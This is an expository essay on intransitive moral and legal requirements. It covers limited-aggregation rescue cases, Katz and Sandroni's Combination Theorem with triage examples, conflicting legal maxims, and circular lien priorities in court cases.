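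The verdict on legs and fingers therefore depends on whether the hospital could also save the life. Derek Parfit, Alastair Norcross and John Halstead all find this incredible. Suppose the hospital knows that it can save either the legs or the fingers, but isn't sure whether it could save the dying person instead. On this view, it ought to find out, because the answer determines whom it should help, even though it will let that person die either way. It is also hard to see how respect for the dying person could require the hospital to save other people's legs.

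Voorhoeve replies that a claim can matter through the alternatives it rules out. It would be disrespectful to the dying person to save fingers instead, but not to save legs. He argues that ordinary morality already works this way, and gives the example of a spare room. You may decline to take in an asylum seeker, because doing so would disrupt your life for months. Then an old acquaintance asks to stay, and you once promised to return his hospitality. You may not break the promise just to be left alone, but you may break it to house the asylum seeker. Since you must now put up with a guest anyway, you choose to house the asylum seeker, which does more good. The acquaintance's request changes what you do even though you turn him down, and if you could not remember whether he had asked, you would have to check.

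The example shows that an option can matter without being chosen, but it contains only a weak intransitivity. You were always free to take in the asylum seeker, and the promise merely removes the option of living alone. The hospital, by contrast, is *required* to save the fingers over the legs when those are the only options, and the presence of the dying person has to reverse that requirement. Voorhoeve can say that once the fingers are ruled out, they no longer count against the legs. This works only if the hospital applies the rule about gravity first. If the hospital began by dropping the life, which loses to the legs, it would go on to save the fingers. Voorhoeve's answer is a form of filtering, the method that would have sent the flood rescuer out on plan B.

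Saving the legs is then right with three options but wrong once the option of saving the life is removed, which violates contraction consistency. Voorhoeve denies that the options stay the same, arguing that saving fingers while someone could be saved from death is a different act from saving fingers when nobody is dying, because only the first is disrespectful.

Tomlin finds this convincing and points out that utilitarians need the same argument. Suppose a utilitarian must award some good to candidate A, B or C. Everyone else would be happiest if A got it, and happier with B than with C. But C would be so miserable at losing to A that this outweighs the others' preference. Comparing two candidates at a time, the utilitarian should choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. The natural response is that choosing A when this upsets C is a different option from choosing A over B, and Tomlin thinks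 defenders of limited aggregation can respond in the same way. But we can establish that C will be miserable without knowing whom we ought to choose, whereas whether it is disrespectful to save the fingers depends on whether the dying person's claim ought to have ruled that out, which is the point in dispute.

In *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?*, Privitera (2017) argues that Voorhoeve's theory faces two problems because it requires a cyclic pattern of choice, and that Voorhoeve's solution fails. One worry is that the theory could require agents to bear unnecessary burdens.

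### Reasons that hold only between two options

Mann accepts Voorhoeve's defence of his consistency but thinks he is wrong to dismiss slight claims once and for all. Her counterexample is easy to put in terms of legs and fingers. The hospital can save:

- one life,
- 1,000 legs, or
- 999 legs and 1,000,000 fingers.

The last option is required over each of the others in pairwise comparisons, so there is no cycle. Its 999 legs outweigh the life even without the fingers, and the fingers easily make up for saving one leg fewer. Yet under Voorhoeve's method, the fingers don't count even against a leg, because a life is also at stake, so the method selects the 1,000 legs. The fingers are excluded out of respect for the person whose life is at stake, but the hospital lets that person die, and a million people lose a finger so that one more person can keep a leg.

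A related problem arises when the same person could end up in any of three conditions. For example, one option might cure a dying person but leave a million others with headaches, another might cure the headaches but let that person die, and a third might let everyone die. If we measure each claim from the worst that could happen to its holder, curing the headaches also counts as saving a million lives. The headache sufferers' claims become as strong as the dying person's, and their slightly greater total favors curing the headaches. Mann tries other baselines and finds counterexamples to those too. The problem does not arise with only two options, because each person can then be in at most two conditions.

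Mann concludes that claims give reasons only for choosing one option *rather than another*. If some option is undefeated in every pair, the agent should choose it, or one of them if there are several. In a cycle, the agent should ask how much can be said for each option against the one that defeats it:

- The life loses to the legs, but a claim of 100 still counts in its favour.
- The legs lose to the fingers, with claims of 10,000 in their favour.
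- The fingers lose to the life, with nothing in their favour, since none of their claims counts against a life.

The hospital should therefore save the legs, as it should on Voorhoeve's view. Mann compares the options to three boxers who have each beaten one of the others. If two of them lost on points and the third was knocked out, the knockout seems the worst defeat. In larger cycles, where an option may lose to several others, Mann judges each option by its worst defeat.

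Campbell Brown has proposed treating all the options in a cycle as permissible. Mann objects that this would let the hospital save the fingers while someone dies, which limited aggregation was supposed to prevent. Choosing the option with the narrowest defeat would be no better, because it would also save the fingers. They lose to the life by only 100, whereas the life loses to the legs by 9,900 and the legs lose to the fingers by 990,000.

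Mann's rule gives the intuitive answer in these cases, but it makes the loss of contraction consistency harder to explain away. On her account, the dying person's presence does not change the reasons for saving the fingers rather than the legs. The hospital must save the legs even though it has more reason to save the fingers. The only defence of this choice is that the other options are defeated more badly.

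### Groups with mixed injuries

Tomlin's own objections concern choices between only two groups, whose members face different injuries. He supposes that ten severe impairments outweigh one death and ten mild impairments outweigh one severe one, but that mild impairments don't count against a death. A lifeboat crew can reach either 100 people facing mild impairment or ten facing severe impairment. Their ethics adviser tells them to save the 100. On the way, they learn that someone in the larger group is dying, which makes them more determined to save that group. But when they radio the adviser, they are told to turn round and save the ten.

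This happens if the adviser measures every claim against the strongest claim in either group. The dying person's claim makes the hundred mild impairments in her group irrelevant, and on its own it cannot outweigh the ten severe ones. Tomlin objects that adding a claim to a group should never weaken the case for saving it. The adviser's verdicts also form a cycle if we treat saving the hundred without the dying person as a separate option. We would be required to save the hundred rather than the ten, the ten rather than all 101, and surely all 101 rather than only the hundred.

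Measuring each claim only against claims in the other group would keep the lifeboat on course, but it causes a problem in other cases. Suppose the claims of ten people facing severe impairment slightly outweigh the claim of one dying person. Now add one person facing mild impairment to the dying person's group, and a billion such people to the other. The one added claim counts, because the most serious claim it competes with is a severe impairment. The billion don't count, because they compete with a death. The one added claim can therefore tip the balance towards the dying person's group, even though the other group gained a billion claims of the same kind.

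Respect for the dying person can't justify this switch, because letting her die for the sake of the ten was already permissible, and also helping a billion others doesn't make it more disrespectful. Tomlin fears that no way of measuring relevance can both give equal claims equal weight and ensure that an added claim never counts against its own group. In *The relevance view*, Mann defends measuring claims against the other group. Mann (2026), a summary of her doctoral thesis, returns to Tomlin's criticisms and extends the view beyond the simple cases Voorhoeve designed it for.

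Joe Horton raised a similar problem in 2018 and called it a fatal dilemma. Hart (2024) restates it with hospital wards in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*. Hart ranks death as the worst harm, followed by paraplegia, losing a limb and losing a finger. Two claims at one level balance one at the level above, and a claim counts against others up to two levels higher. Ward A has one dying patient and Ward B has 1,000 patients about to lose a finger. The hospital should help Ward A, because losing a finger is three levels below death. Then 100 people facing paraplegia arrive in Ward A, and five facing the loss of a limb arrive in Ward B.

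Some versions of limited aggregation now favour Ward B, because they hold that the five limbs outweigh the life and the 1,000 fingers outweigh the 100 paraplegias. Yet Ward A gained more patients than Ward B did, and their injuries are worse. Hart agrees with Horton that this result is devastating, and concludes that limited aggregationists must still help Ward A.

They then face the other half of the dilemma. If the four groups were in separate wards, the limbs would win against the life and the fingers would win against the paraplegias. But if the two winning groups are merged into one ward and the two losing groups into another, the losers win. Hart argues that every version of limited aggregation has this consequence, because we could also have paired the groups so that the life wins against the fingers and the paraplegias win against the limbs.

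These four verdicts form a strict cycle: limbs over life, life over fingers, fingers over paraplegias, and paraplegias over limbs. No verdict on the merged wards could be consistent with both ways of pairing the groups. Hart replies that victories in separate contests need not add up to an overall victory. A football team whose players are each worse than their counterparts can still win if they play well together. Under limited aggregation, claims do interact, since a dying patient in one ward stops the fingers in the other from counting. The analogy therefore supports the view's coherence, but it gives no independent reason to think claims interact this way.

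Horton's *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio* (2020) uses cases involving risk to argue that no view of this kind can be adequate. Wu's *Aggregation and Reductio* (2021) shows that the same argument works without risk, and traces the conflict to certain principles about choices made over time. Wu rejects those principles, partly because they also conflict with intuitions about prerogatives and cyclical preferences. The appeal to cyclical preferences will not persuade someone who already thinks that cycles discredit limited aggregation.

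### Worse outcomes, and adding up every claim

Larry Temkin applies the same thinking to the value of outcomes. It seems worse for 1,000 people to lose a leg than for one person to die, and worse for a million to lose a finger than for 1,000 to lose a leg, but worse for one person to die than for a million to lose a finger. Temkin uses such cases to question whether "better than, all things considered" is transitive. He suggests that the factors relevant to an outcome's value can change depending on what we compare it with.

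That is a more radical conclusion than a cycle of requirements. Tomlin thinks there was never much reason to expect "ought to be chosen over" to be transitive, but that giving up the transitivity of "better than" would be a significant loss. Outcomes that form a circle cannot each have a fixed amount of value. Voorhoeve's appeal to disrespect is also harder to use here, because natural disasters could produce all three outcomes without anyone choosing them.

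Full aggregation keeps transitivity by counting every claim in every comparison. It ranks the fingers first, the legs second and the life last. The argument for it starts from two judgements that limited aggregationists already accept, that the legs outweigh the life and the fingers outweigh the legs. If requirements are transitive, the fingers must also outweigh the life. Utilitarianism has this result, and so do standard theories that give extra weight to the worst off or to equality, although they may require more fingers to reach it. Always meeting the gravest claim would also avoid the cycle, but the hospital would then have to save one life rather than any number of legs.

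Defenders of full aggregation also have an explanation for why its verdict seems wrong. John Broome and Michael Huemer argue that the intuitions against it are unreliable, and several critics blame the unimaginably large numbers involved. Mann's thesis defends limited aggregation against this charge. Large numbers cannot be the whole explanation, because with the strengths assumed here, full aggregation requires the hospital to let someone die to save only 101 fingers, a number anyone can imagine. If a finger counted for much less, the number would be higher, but some number of fingers would always be enough to outweigh the life.

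A similar choice arose in Oregon in 1990, when officials were setting priorities for Medicaid, the American public health programme for people on low incomes. They recommended putting tooth capping before treatment for terminal appendicitis because it was more cost-effective, and the public protested. Voorhoeve takes the outcry as evidence that people's moral sentiments fit his view. Daniel Hausman attributes it instead to compassion for those whom the policy would have left to die. Either way, the outcry is evidence against full aggregation as an account of what people believe, but it doesn't favour limited aggregation over always meeting the gravest claim, since both would have put appendicitis first.

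## Emergency-room triage under two doctrines

A strict cycle can arise even when no rule ignores any difference between options, however small. Katz and Sandroni show this with an emergency room that has one doctor on duty. A man is far more seriously injured than a stranger, who is far more seriously injured than the man's wife. Any two of the three may need treatment at the same time. Negligence law obliges the doctor to take reasonable care, which means treating the patient with the worse injuries first. But the husband and wife have agreed that she goes ahead of him, and between them freedom of contract overrides negligence.

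| Patients present | First by need | First by agreement | The doctor must treat first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husband and stranger | husband | (does not apply) | the husband |
| Stranger and wife | stranger | (does not apply) | the stranger |
| Wife and husband | husband | wife | the wife |

If all three patients arrive together, the doctor faces a prohibition dilemma, because whichever patient goes first, the law requires one of the others to go before them. Planning the whole queue doesn't help, because each of the six possible orders breaks at least one of the three requirements.

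The cycle is strict only if the agreement binds the doctor. If she were merely allowed to honour it, she could treat either spouse first when only the two of them were present, and with all three present she would have to start with the husband. One may well doubt that a private agreement could oblige a doctor to pass over the patient with the worse injuries. Katz and Sandroni assume that it can, but they also give two variants in which another doctrine does the same work:

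- *An attacker and a victim.* The patient with the worst injuries attacked the patient with the slightest, and both were hurt in the fight. A doctrine of "equitable consideration" puts the victim ahead of the attacker. It has no bearing on the stranger, whom the attacker never touched.
- *A captain and a passenger.* The patient with the worst injuries owes a fiduciary duty to the patient with the slightest, as a ship's captain might to a passenger. Such a duty typically forbids him to benefit at her expense, even if he would gain more than she would lose. He owes no such duty to the stranger.

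### Silence treated as a tie

Under lexical priority, a weaker rule decides between two options only if every stronger rule ranks them equally. The stranger is not a party to the spouses' agreement, so the agreement does not rank the husband and the stranger at all, even as equals. A doctor who therefore moves on to need is treating the missing ranking as a tie.

If the agreement really rated the husband level with the stranger, and the stranger level with the wife, a transitive ranking would also put the husband level with the wife, but the agreement puts her ahead. We could turn the agreement into a complete ranking by giving the stranger a place in it, and there are two modest ways to do so:

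- *Level with the husband, and so below the wife.* Need then separates the two men, and the order is wife, husband, stranger. The stranger waits behind a woman with lesser injuries because of an agreement between two other people.
- *Level with the wife, and so above the husband.* Need then separates the stranger from the wife, and the order is stranger, wife, husband. The husband offered to wait for his wife and now has to wait for the stranger as well.

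Every other way of completing the ranking also puts the stranger below the wife or above the husband. The order stranger, wife, husband has some appeal, since the husband is free to give up his own place but not the stranger's. Ranking the stranger above the attacker is harder to justify, because the attacker has not agreed to give up anything and has done the stranger no wrong.

Reversing the priority of the two doctrines would also remove the cycle. Need applies to all three pairs, so it would decide them all if it came first. The agreement would then count only between equally injured spouses.

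One could also try to save a complete ranking by redescribing the options, as with the dinner guest's apple, so that treating the wife first under an agreement is a different act from treating her first without one. This removes the cycle, but Katz and Sandroni object that it leaves gaps in the ranking. Treating the wife first under the agreement is possible only when the husband is the other patient, so nobody can ever choose between that act and treating the stranger.

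### The Combination Theorem

Katz and Sandroni prove that no reasonable method of combining doctrines can rule out such results in general. In their model, a doctrine works like a legal system, except that it may be "not applicable" to some pairs of options. They concentrate on doctrines whose verdicts all fit some complete ranking of the options. Need fits the ranking husband, stranger, wife. The agreement fits any ranking that puts the wife above the husband.

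A method of combination takes a list of doctrines and returns a legal system with a verdict on every pair. The main condition on it is *doctrinal unanimity*: if at least one doctrine applies to a pair, and all the doctrines that apply agree, then the legal system must give the verdict they agree on. The *Combination Theorem* is as follows:

If there are at least three options and at least two doctrines, no method of combining the doctrines that satisfies doctrinal unanimity can guarantee a legal system without cycles.

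"Cycles" here includes the circular choices that weak intransitivity can produce. Doctrinal unanimity is more demanding than it looks. It would be odd for the law to forbid what every relevant doctrine allows, but unanimity matters mostly for pairs to which only one doctrine applies, where that doctrine alone determines the result.

A triangle with the options x, y and z at its corners illustrates the proof. An arrow along a side points to the option that the agent must choose from the two that the side connects.

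1. Doctrine D1 supplies an arrow from y to x and another from z to y. It leaves the side between x and z blank. It is orderly, because it fits the ranking x, y, z.
2. Doctrine D2 supplies only an arrow from x to z. It is orderly too, because it fits any ranking with z above x.
3. Lay one drawing on top of the other. Each side now has exactly one arrow, and doctrinal unanimity obliges the legal system to keep all three.
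4. The arrows run from x to z, from z to y and from y back to x, so x is required over y, y over z, and z over x.

If there are more than two doctrines, the extra ones can repeat D2. Unanimity fixes all three sides, so the choice of method for combining the doctrines makes no difference here.

D1 and D2 never contradict each other, whereas need and agreement give opposite verdicts on the two spouses. Katz and Sandroni stress that this difference does not affect the combined verdicts, which are the same whether the weaker doctrine gives no verdict on a pair or gives one that the stronger doctrine overrides.

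They also give a milder version of the proof, using three patients whose injuries are equally serious: an officer and a passenger from a boat that has had an accident, and an officer from another ship. A special-duty doctrine puts a passenger ahead of an officer responsible for her, and ranks members of the same profession by need. A triage doctrine ranks by need any two patients who have no special relationship or belong to the same profession. Both doctrines let the doctor choose between the two officers. Only the triage doctrine applies to the passenger and the officer from the other ship, and again the doctor may choose. Only the special-duty doctrine applies to the passenger and her own officer, and she must go first. The result is weak intransitivity, and when all three arrive together, the doctor may start with anyone except the passenger's own officer.

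### How the theorem differs from Arrow's

Arrow's theorem concerns ways of turning several people's complete and transitive rankings of three or more options into one such ranking for the group. No method that works for every set of individual rankings satisfies all of these conditions:

- *The Pareto principle.* If everyone ranks one option above another, so does the group.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives.* The group's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.
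- *No dictator.* There is no one person whose strict preferences always become the group's.

Doctrinal unanimity resembles the Pareto principle, as Katz and Sandroni note, but their theorem doesn't need a counterpart of independence or a condition excluding dictators. It needs fewer assumptions because doctrines, unlike Arrow's voters, don't have to cover every pair. If they did, a legal system could satisfy unanimity and avoid cycles by always following one doctrine or by combining them all lexically. A doctrine that doesn't cover some pairs cannot act as a dictator in this way, because unanimity leaves those pairs to the doctrines that do cover them.

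### Three laws and the maxims that rank them

Lawyers have three traditional maxims for deciding which of two conflicting laws prevails. The higher law defeats the lower (*lex superior*), the more specific defeats the more general (*lex specialis*), and the later defeats the earlier (*lex posterior*). Suppose three laws of equal rank set the price of a licence:

- Law A (1990): a licence for a fishing boat costs $100.
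- Law B (2010): a licence for any boat costs $200.
- Law C (2000): a pensioner pays $50 for any licence.

A is more specific than B, since every fishing boat is a boat. C is neither more specific nor more general than the other two, because not all boat owners are pensioners and pensioners hold licences for other things. If specificity outranks recency, the pairs come out as follows:

- *A or B.* A is more specific and prevails, although B is later. A fisherman below pension age pays $100.
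- *B or C.* Specificity is silent, and B is later. A pensioner with a yacht pays $200.
- *C or A.* Specificity is silent, and C is later. Between 2000 and 2010, when B did not yet exist, a pensioner with a fishing boat paid $50.

A pensioner who applies for a fishing-boat licence today comes under all three laws. Whichever price the harbour office charges, another of these laws prevails over the law that sets that price.

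Only recency applies to B and C and to C and A, so doctrinal unanimity alone settles that B prevails over C and C over A. Intransitivity is then avoided only if B also prevails over A. Any legal system that respects unanimity and lets A, the older and more specific law, survive against B therefore has an intransitivity here.

Putting recency first gives the order B, C, A. But specificity would never count, because the three laws have different dates. The younger fisherman would pay $200, and every new general law would cancel the exceptions made by earlier laws.

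Rank does not remove the cycle when all three laws come from the same legislature, because they have equal rank. If rank is applied first, a law ranked above the other two prevails over both, and a law ranked below them loses to both, so a strict cycle is possible only when all three laws have equal rank.

### What legal theorists say about the maxims

Everyone agrees that rank comes first, but there is less agreement about whether recency or specificity comes next. Prakken (1993), in *A logical framework for modelling legal argument*, reports that most legal scholars seem to put recency before specificity, that Giovanni Sartor does the reverse, and that one could deny that either has priority. Guarinoni (2001), in *Después, mas alto y excepcional*, goes through the possible clashes between two laws and concludes that specificity always defeats recency, so recency matters only when no other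 maxim separates the laws. Alf Ross, Norberto Bobbio and Daniel Mendonca hold that each sometimes prevails over the other. Guarinoni replies that when recency seems to win, lawyers have decided that the earlier law was not an exception to the later one, and so was not more specific in the relevant sense.

In an Argentine ruling from 2000, which Guarinoni cites, judges disagreed about whether a provision was special. It made every court order fixing lawyers' fees open to appeal, while a later provision excluded appeals against decisions in cases below a certain value. The majority of the civil appeals court treated the provision on fees as special and held that it remained in force. The minority denied that it was an exception. The two provisions overlap only partly, because some fee orders come from large cases and some decisions in small cases don't concern fees. If judges may call a law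 special when the overlap is only partial, they could also call the pensioners' discount an exception to both boat laws. C would then prevail over A and B, and the cycle would disappear.

Zorzetto (2012), in *The Lex Specialis Principle and its Uses in Legal Argumentation*, finds serious disagreement of this kind among lawyers and judges in every field of law. Zorzetto treats being special as a relation between two particular rules. The same rule can conflict with one more general rule and be compatible with another. This fits the licence example, where specificity can decide between A and B without bearing on C.

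The timing of repeal offers another solution. *Is Lex Posterior Necessary in Legal Systems?* (Relac 2025) explains that lawyers usually take a later law to implicitly repeal an earlier one that conflicts with it. According to Guarinoni, a law that loses to a later one ceases to be valid, while a law that loses to a more specific one still applies outside the exception. On this view, C abolished A's price for pensioners in 2000. No special price for pensioners' fishing boats remained to defeat B when it was enacted in 2010, so B displaced C and the pensioner pays $200. This removes the cycle without re-ranking the three laws, provided that A does not revive when C is displaced. The solution depends on the laws having been enacted one at a time, so it does not help with the three patients in the emergency room, who have no comparable history.

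None of the maxims is a law of logic. Relac points out that a legal system could avoid contradictions just as well by letting the earlier law prevail. Legislators and judges are therefore free to change how the maxims work, and formal models of legal reasoning illustrate some of the options. In Prakken's model, a weaker maxim applies only if the stronger one ranks two laws as equal. If the stronger maxim doesn't compare them at all, recency can't decide between them, so no cycle forms, but C's conflicts with A and B go unresolved.

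Brewka, in *Well-Founded Semantics for Extended Logic Programs with Dynamic Preferences*, models a conflict between two principles, one favoring the later law and the other the higher-ranking law. A lender has possession of a ship as security for a loan and wants to know whether her claim is "perfected", which roughly means good against other creditors. It is perfected under the Uniform Commercial Code, which is the later law. The Ship Mortgage Act, which ranks higher because it is federal, requires a statement she has not filed, so under that law her claim is not perfected. Neither answer follows in the model until Brewka adds that rank takes precedence over recency, which means the claim is not perfected. Brewka stipulates that preferences among laws are transitive and never run both ways. This excludes cycles and leaves open what a court should do if its maxims produce one.

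Special conflict rules can clash more directly. Prakken describes a provision of the Dutch civil code under which the rules on leases of business premises prevail over those for other contracts, and a similar provision for labour contracts. If a lease rule conflicts with a labour rule, each provision gives priority to the rule for its own type of contract. The two provisions are themselves rules about contracts, so each also has priority over the other by its own terms. Prakken leaves the solution to further research.

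Most of this literature compares laws two at a time. Guarinoni's tables, for example, show which of two laws prevails for every combination of rank, specificity and date, but a cycle appears only when a third law is added.

### How far the theorem reaches

The Combination Theorem shows that no method of combining doctrines is safe for every list of them, but not that any particular pair produces a cycle. Need and agreement, for instance, produce a strict cycle only when the stranger is less badly hurt than the husband and more badly hurt than the wife. If the stranger is more badly hurt than both spouses, the order is stranger, wife, husband. If he is less badly hurt than both, the order is wife, husband, stranger.

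Another of Katz and Sandroni's triage rules shows how much can depend on the facts. A committee ranks patients on three factors, and the patient who ranks first on the most factors gets the only available treatment. The doctor breaks ties.

| Factor | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of injury | Bea | Al | Chloe |
| Benefit from treatment | Chloe | Al | Bea |
| Fairness | Al | Bea | Chloe |

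In pairs, Al beats Bea, Bea beats Chloe, and Al beats Chloe, so there is no cycle. Swapping second and third place on both benefit and fairness creates one: Bea beats Al, Al beats Chloe, and Chloe beats Bea. Each factor ranks all three patients, so the cycle comes from counting factors instead of ranking them, not from gaps in the rankings. With the original table, if all three patients arrive together, each comes first on one factor, so the doctor may treat Chloe. But if only Chloe and one of the others arrived, the doctor would have to turn Chloe away. This violates contraction consistency even though there is no cycle.

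Katz and Sandroni call cycles in actual legal systems "rampant", which goes well beyond the theorem. They chose the doctrines in the proof for that purpose, but a legislature needs a method that works only for the doctrines it has. Their evidence about real law comes from examples, and each example holds only if it describes the doctrines involved correctly. The theorem does give some reason to expect more cases, because legislatures and courts keep adding doctrines of limited scope and seldom check how they combine when there are three options.

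Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed that any principle of fairness can form a cycle with the Pareto principle, and concluded that the law should reject principles of fairness. Katz and Sandroni reply that, by the theorem, combining almost any two doctrines can lead to a cycle, so this possibility alone is not a good enough reason to abandon fairness. Their reply succeeds against an argument that relies only on the possibility of a cycle, but it does not help the doctor with three patients in front of her. Katz and Sandroni accept that some intransitivities are unreasonable and that one has to judge case by case which they are.

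## Buyers and creditors who each outrank the next

Property lawyers knew about legal cycles long before anyone proved the Combination Theorem. Suppose the owner of a plot of land sells it to Buyer 1, then fraudulently sells it again to Buyer 2 and a third time to Buyer 3. Buyer 1 never enters the purchase in the public land records. Buyer 2 records, but knows about Buyer 1. Buyer 3 records after Buyer 2 and has never heard of Buyer 1. Katz and Sandroni, who use this example, list three rules that a court would apply. From weakest to strongest, they are:

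1. An earlier purchase prevails over a later one.
2. A recorded purchase prevails over an unrecorded one. If both buyers recorded, the first to record prevails.
3. A later buyer who knew of an earlier purchase loses to the earlier buyer, even if only the later buyer recorded.

Buyer 1 beats Buyer 2 because Buyer 2 recorded but knew of the sale to Buyer 1. Buyer 2 beats Buyer 3 because both recorded and Buyer 2 did so first. Buyer 3 beats Buyer 1 because Buyer 3 recorded without knowing of the sale to Buyer 1, who never recorded. This is a strict cycle, and if all three buyers go to court, the judge faces a prohibition dilemma.

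The structure is the same as in the emergency room. The recording rule on its own ranks all three buyers, in the order 2, 3, 1. The rule about knowledge applies only to Buyers 1 and 2, and it puts Buyer 1, who is last in that order, ahead of Buyer 2, who is first, as the spouses' agreement did. This rule makes sense because recording exists to warn later buyers, and Buyer 2 already knew about Buyer 1's purchase. Without it, Buyer 2 could knowingly take Buyer 1's land by getting to the records office first.

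Wood, in *Circular Priorities in Secured Transactions Law*, argues that circles involving a buyer are only apparent. In his example, two lenders have claims on a trader's goods, and a customer buys the goods knowing that the sale breaches the second lender's agreement but not knowing about the first lender. The first lender outranks the second, the second outranks the customer, and the customer outranks the first. According to Wood, the sale extinguishes the first lender's claim, so the customer owns the goods subject to the second lender's claim and no ranking is needed.

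This works because only one of the three is a buyer. When all three are buyers, each rule extinguishes someone's claim, and the result depends on which claim is extinguished first. If Buyer 1 loses their claim first, Buyer 2 gets the plot. If Buyer 2 does, Buyer 3 gets it, and if Buyer 3 does, Buyer 1 gets it. Taking the sales in chronological order would favour Buyer 3, since Buyer 2 immediately lost to Buyer 1, who later lost to Buyer 3. But Buyer 3 could have found Buyer 2's purchase in the records before paying.

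### Creditors with claims on one house

Creditors can form the same circle. A *lien* is a creditor's right to take payment from a particular asset, and several creditors may have liens on the same asset. Their ranking matters only if the asset sells for less than the total of their claims.

Chief Justice Eagen (1978) of the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania dealt with a case of this kind in *In Re 250 Bell Road, Etc*. In 1966 a company called Boenning won a judgment for debt against John and Helen Jennings, which gave it a lien on their house. The lien would lapse after five years unless Boenning renewed it. Boenning took steps to enforce the debt in time, but never entered them in the public index.

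In 1971 John McCoy lent the couple money on a mortgage. He knew about Boenning's lien, but his lawyer assured him that a court would strike it down. The court did not, and Boenning outranked McCoy because he had known about the lien. McCoy outranked two later creditors, Margolies and Jay Vending, because his mortgage was on record before their claims. Margolies and Jay Vending outranked Boenning because the index did not show that Boenning had kept its lien alive, and nobody proved that they knew. The four claims came to about $117,000, and the sale of the house left $66,679.50 to pay them.

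### Subordination agreements

A contract can also create a circle of priorities. Christenfeld and Goodstein (2013) explain in *Circular Lien Priorities* that the Uniform Commercial Code, the model for American states' commercial law, generally allows a lender to give up its priority by agreement. Justice Gonzalez (1987) of the Supreme Court of Texas considered such an agreement in *ITT Diversified Credit v. First City Cap*. A bank had the first claim on a company's assets, First City Capital the second and ITT the third. The bank agreed to rank behind ITT so that ITT could lend. The bank therefore outranked First City, First City outranked ITT, and ITT outranked the bank.

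The lower courts gave First City priority over both the bank and ITT. Gonzalez reversed, holding that the agreement should neither help nor harm a creditor who was not a party to it. ITT could collect in the bank's place, but only up to the amount of the bank's claim. First City would then receive whatever remained after the bank's claim, as it had always expected.

Judge Posner (2013) illustrates the limit in *Caterpillar Financial Services v. Peoples National Bank*. Peabody Energy had the first claim on a coal company's equipment, Caterpillar the second, for $7 million, and a bank the third, for $1.8 million. Peabody agreed to rank behind the bank. If Peabody's claim had been for only $1 million, the bank would have come first for $1 million, followed by Caterpillar for its $7 million, and then the bank again for its remaining $800,000. (Peabody's claim was in fact larger than the bank's,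 but the bank lost the case because it could not produce the document creating Peabody's security.)

Wood therefore denies that subordination agreements create true circles. The law ranks the three creditors in an ordinary way, and one of them has promised to hand its money to another. The triage agreement could work similarly. The husband has the greatest need, followed by the stranger and then the wife. If the husband gives his wife his place in the queue and takes hers, the order becomes wife, stranger, husband. The stranger waits behind someone less badly injured than he is, but he would have waited for the husband anyway. He is no worse off as long as treating the wife takes no longer than treating the husband would have.

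### Tax liens

In other cases nobody has made an agreement or forgotten to record anything. Justice Minton, writing for the US Supreme Court in *United States v. New Britain* (1954), had to reconcile federal tax liens with a Connecticut city's liens for property taxes and water charges. Three rules applied:

- Under a federal statute, a mortgage outranks a federal tax lien unless the government filed notice of its lien first.
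- Between a federal tax lien and a city's lien, the earlier one prevails.
- Under state law, the city's lien outranks a mortgage, even an older one.

If the mortgage comes first in time, the federal lien second and the city's lien third, the mortgage outranks the federal lien, the federal lien outranks the city's, and the city's outranks the mortgage. The Connecticut courts had ordered that the city be paid first, then the mortgage lenders, and the federal government last. Minton disagreed, reasoning that the federal government had to be paid after the mortgage lenders but not after later city taxes, even though state law placed those taxes ahead of the mortgages.

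In *United States v. Rahar's Inn, Inc*, Judge Ford (1965) applied this ruling to the assets of a Massachusetts company, which had yielded about $57,500. A bank claimed about $42,700 on its mortgages, and the city had already received $14,000, nearly all of it for charges that arose after the federal liens. Ford set aside about $43,000 for the mortgages and the few older city charges, and gave the federal government the remaining $14,500. The city's $14,000 came out of the money set aside, which left the bank with about $29,000. The bank had lent first and had recorded its mortgages correctly, but it bore almost all of the cost of the city's taxes.

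### Dividing $100,000 among three claims of $60,000

Suppose an asset sells for $100,000, and A, B and C each have a claim of $60,000. A lent first but did not record, B recorded but knew about A, and C recorded later without knowing about A. A therefore outranks B, B outranks C, and C outranks A. The Laboratorium's *With Judge and Bull* (2013) reprints a 1961 passage in which the American legal scholar Grant Gilmore compared a judge facing such a circle to a bull who "paws the ground and roars with rage", but the judge still has to distribute the money.

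Gilmore recommended setting aside the senior claim and paying through it, the method Gonzalez used in Texas:

1. Set aside $60,000, the amount of A's claim.
2. Pay C from that money. C takes all $60,000, so nothing is left for A.
3. Pay B from the rest of the fund, which is $40,000.
4. If anything remained, it would go to C until C's claim was met, and then to A. Here nothing remains.

Courts and commentators have also used or proposed several other methods, with very different results:

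| Method | A receives | B receives | C receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set aside A's claim and pay C through it | $0 | $40,000 | $60,000 |
| Put the party at fault last (B, C, A) | $0 | $60,000 | $40,000 |
| Divide in proportion to the claims | $33,333 | $33,333 | $33,333 |
| Pay in order of time (A, B, C) | $60,000 | $40,000 | $0 |
| Dixon's formula | $20,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |

Dixon's formula comes from a dissent in an 1881 New Jersey case. It gives C whatever exceeds B's claim, gives B whatever exceeds A's claim, and leaves the rest to A.

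### What each method gives up

Setting aside A's claim lets C recover in full while B recovers only two-thirds, even though B outranks C. The defence is that B loses nothing, since B would also have received $40,000 if C had never lent. But C gets a windfall, because someone who lends behind B can't reasonably expect to collect before B.

The court also needs a reason to start with A. If it set aside the amount of B's claim instead and paid A from it, A would receive $60,000, C $40,000 and B nothing. A subordination agreement settles the starting point, because one creditor has agreed to give up its place. For other circles, Wood suggests starting with the creditor whose omission created the circle or, if nobody is at fault, with the earliest claim.

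New Jersey courts have put the party at fault last, which encourages lenders to record. A then loses its priority over B, even though B knew about A and was not harmed by A's failure to record. B collects $60,000 instead of $40,000, so it gains from the arrival of a third creditor even though that creditor has another $60,000 claim on the same asset. The method also cannot resolve the tax-lien circle, where nobody is at fault.

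Proportional division is the simplest method, but it disregards all three priorities. C ends up level with A, although the recording law was supposed to protect C from A's hidden claim. Wood reports Michael Gillooly's explanation that judges may reject this method because they expect secured claims to be ranked. Wood cites two American courts that take this view, one of them a bankruptcy court. Judge Gregg's *Opinion Resolving Entitlement to Chairlift Sale Proceeds*, from that court, concerned three creditors fighting over the money from the sale of a ski lift.

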